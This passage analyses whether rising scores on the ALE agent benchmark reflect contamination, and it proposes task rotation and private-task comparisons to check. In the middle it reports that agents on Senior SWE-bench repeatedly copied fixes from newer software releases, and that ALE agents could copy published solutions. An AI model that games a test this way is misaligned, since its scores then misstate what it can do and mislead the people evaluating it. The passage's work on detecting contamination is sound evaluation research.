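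Some of the higher scores can't be due to training on the released tasks, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already existed when the team published the exam and both scored higher in later runs. Unless Anthropic quietly retrained Opus 4.8, its 11-point gain in Claude Code shows that scores can rise a lot without such training.

Newer models also score higher on other tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 63.9% of OpenAI's internal database-migration tasks, compared with 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's figures for its own models, but memorizing ALE tasks would not explain the improvement.

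Agents can also exploit public material during a test, without having trained on it. Snorkel AI's index of leaderboards, *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, notes that agents on a programming benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, repeatedly copied fixes from newer software releases. Five of that benchmark's tasks no longer count towards its score. ALE's harnesses can search the web too, so agents could copy a published solution to one of its tasks.

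The ALE team's main defence is its plan to rotate tasks every six months, which would make the first rotation due around December 2026. ALE v1.1 does not look like a full rotation, since it is smaller than the June set and its examples include several June tasks.

Snorkel AI also says that the official leaderboard is meant to be scored on held-out private tasks. But it describes the v1.1 results as an evaluation on the 122 public tasks, so the current scores don't seem to have the protection that private tasks provide.

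Rotating the tasks will make scores harder to compare over time. The original Last-Exam tasks are all public, and the private pool has no ready replacements for them. Unless the team writes new tasks of similar difficulty, a future set could be easier, which would raise scores even if agents hadn't improved. Running a few older agents, such as Codex with GPT-5.5, on each new set would show how much the difficulty had changed.

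The team could also use the private tasks to test directly for contamination, by running a new model and one from before June on public and private tasks of similar difficulty. If only the new model scored clearly higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, the likely reason would be training on the released tasks.
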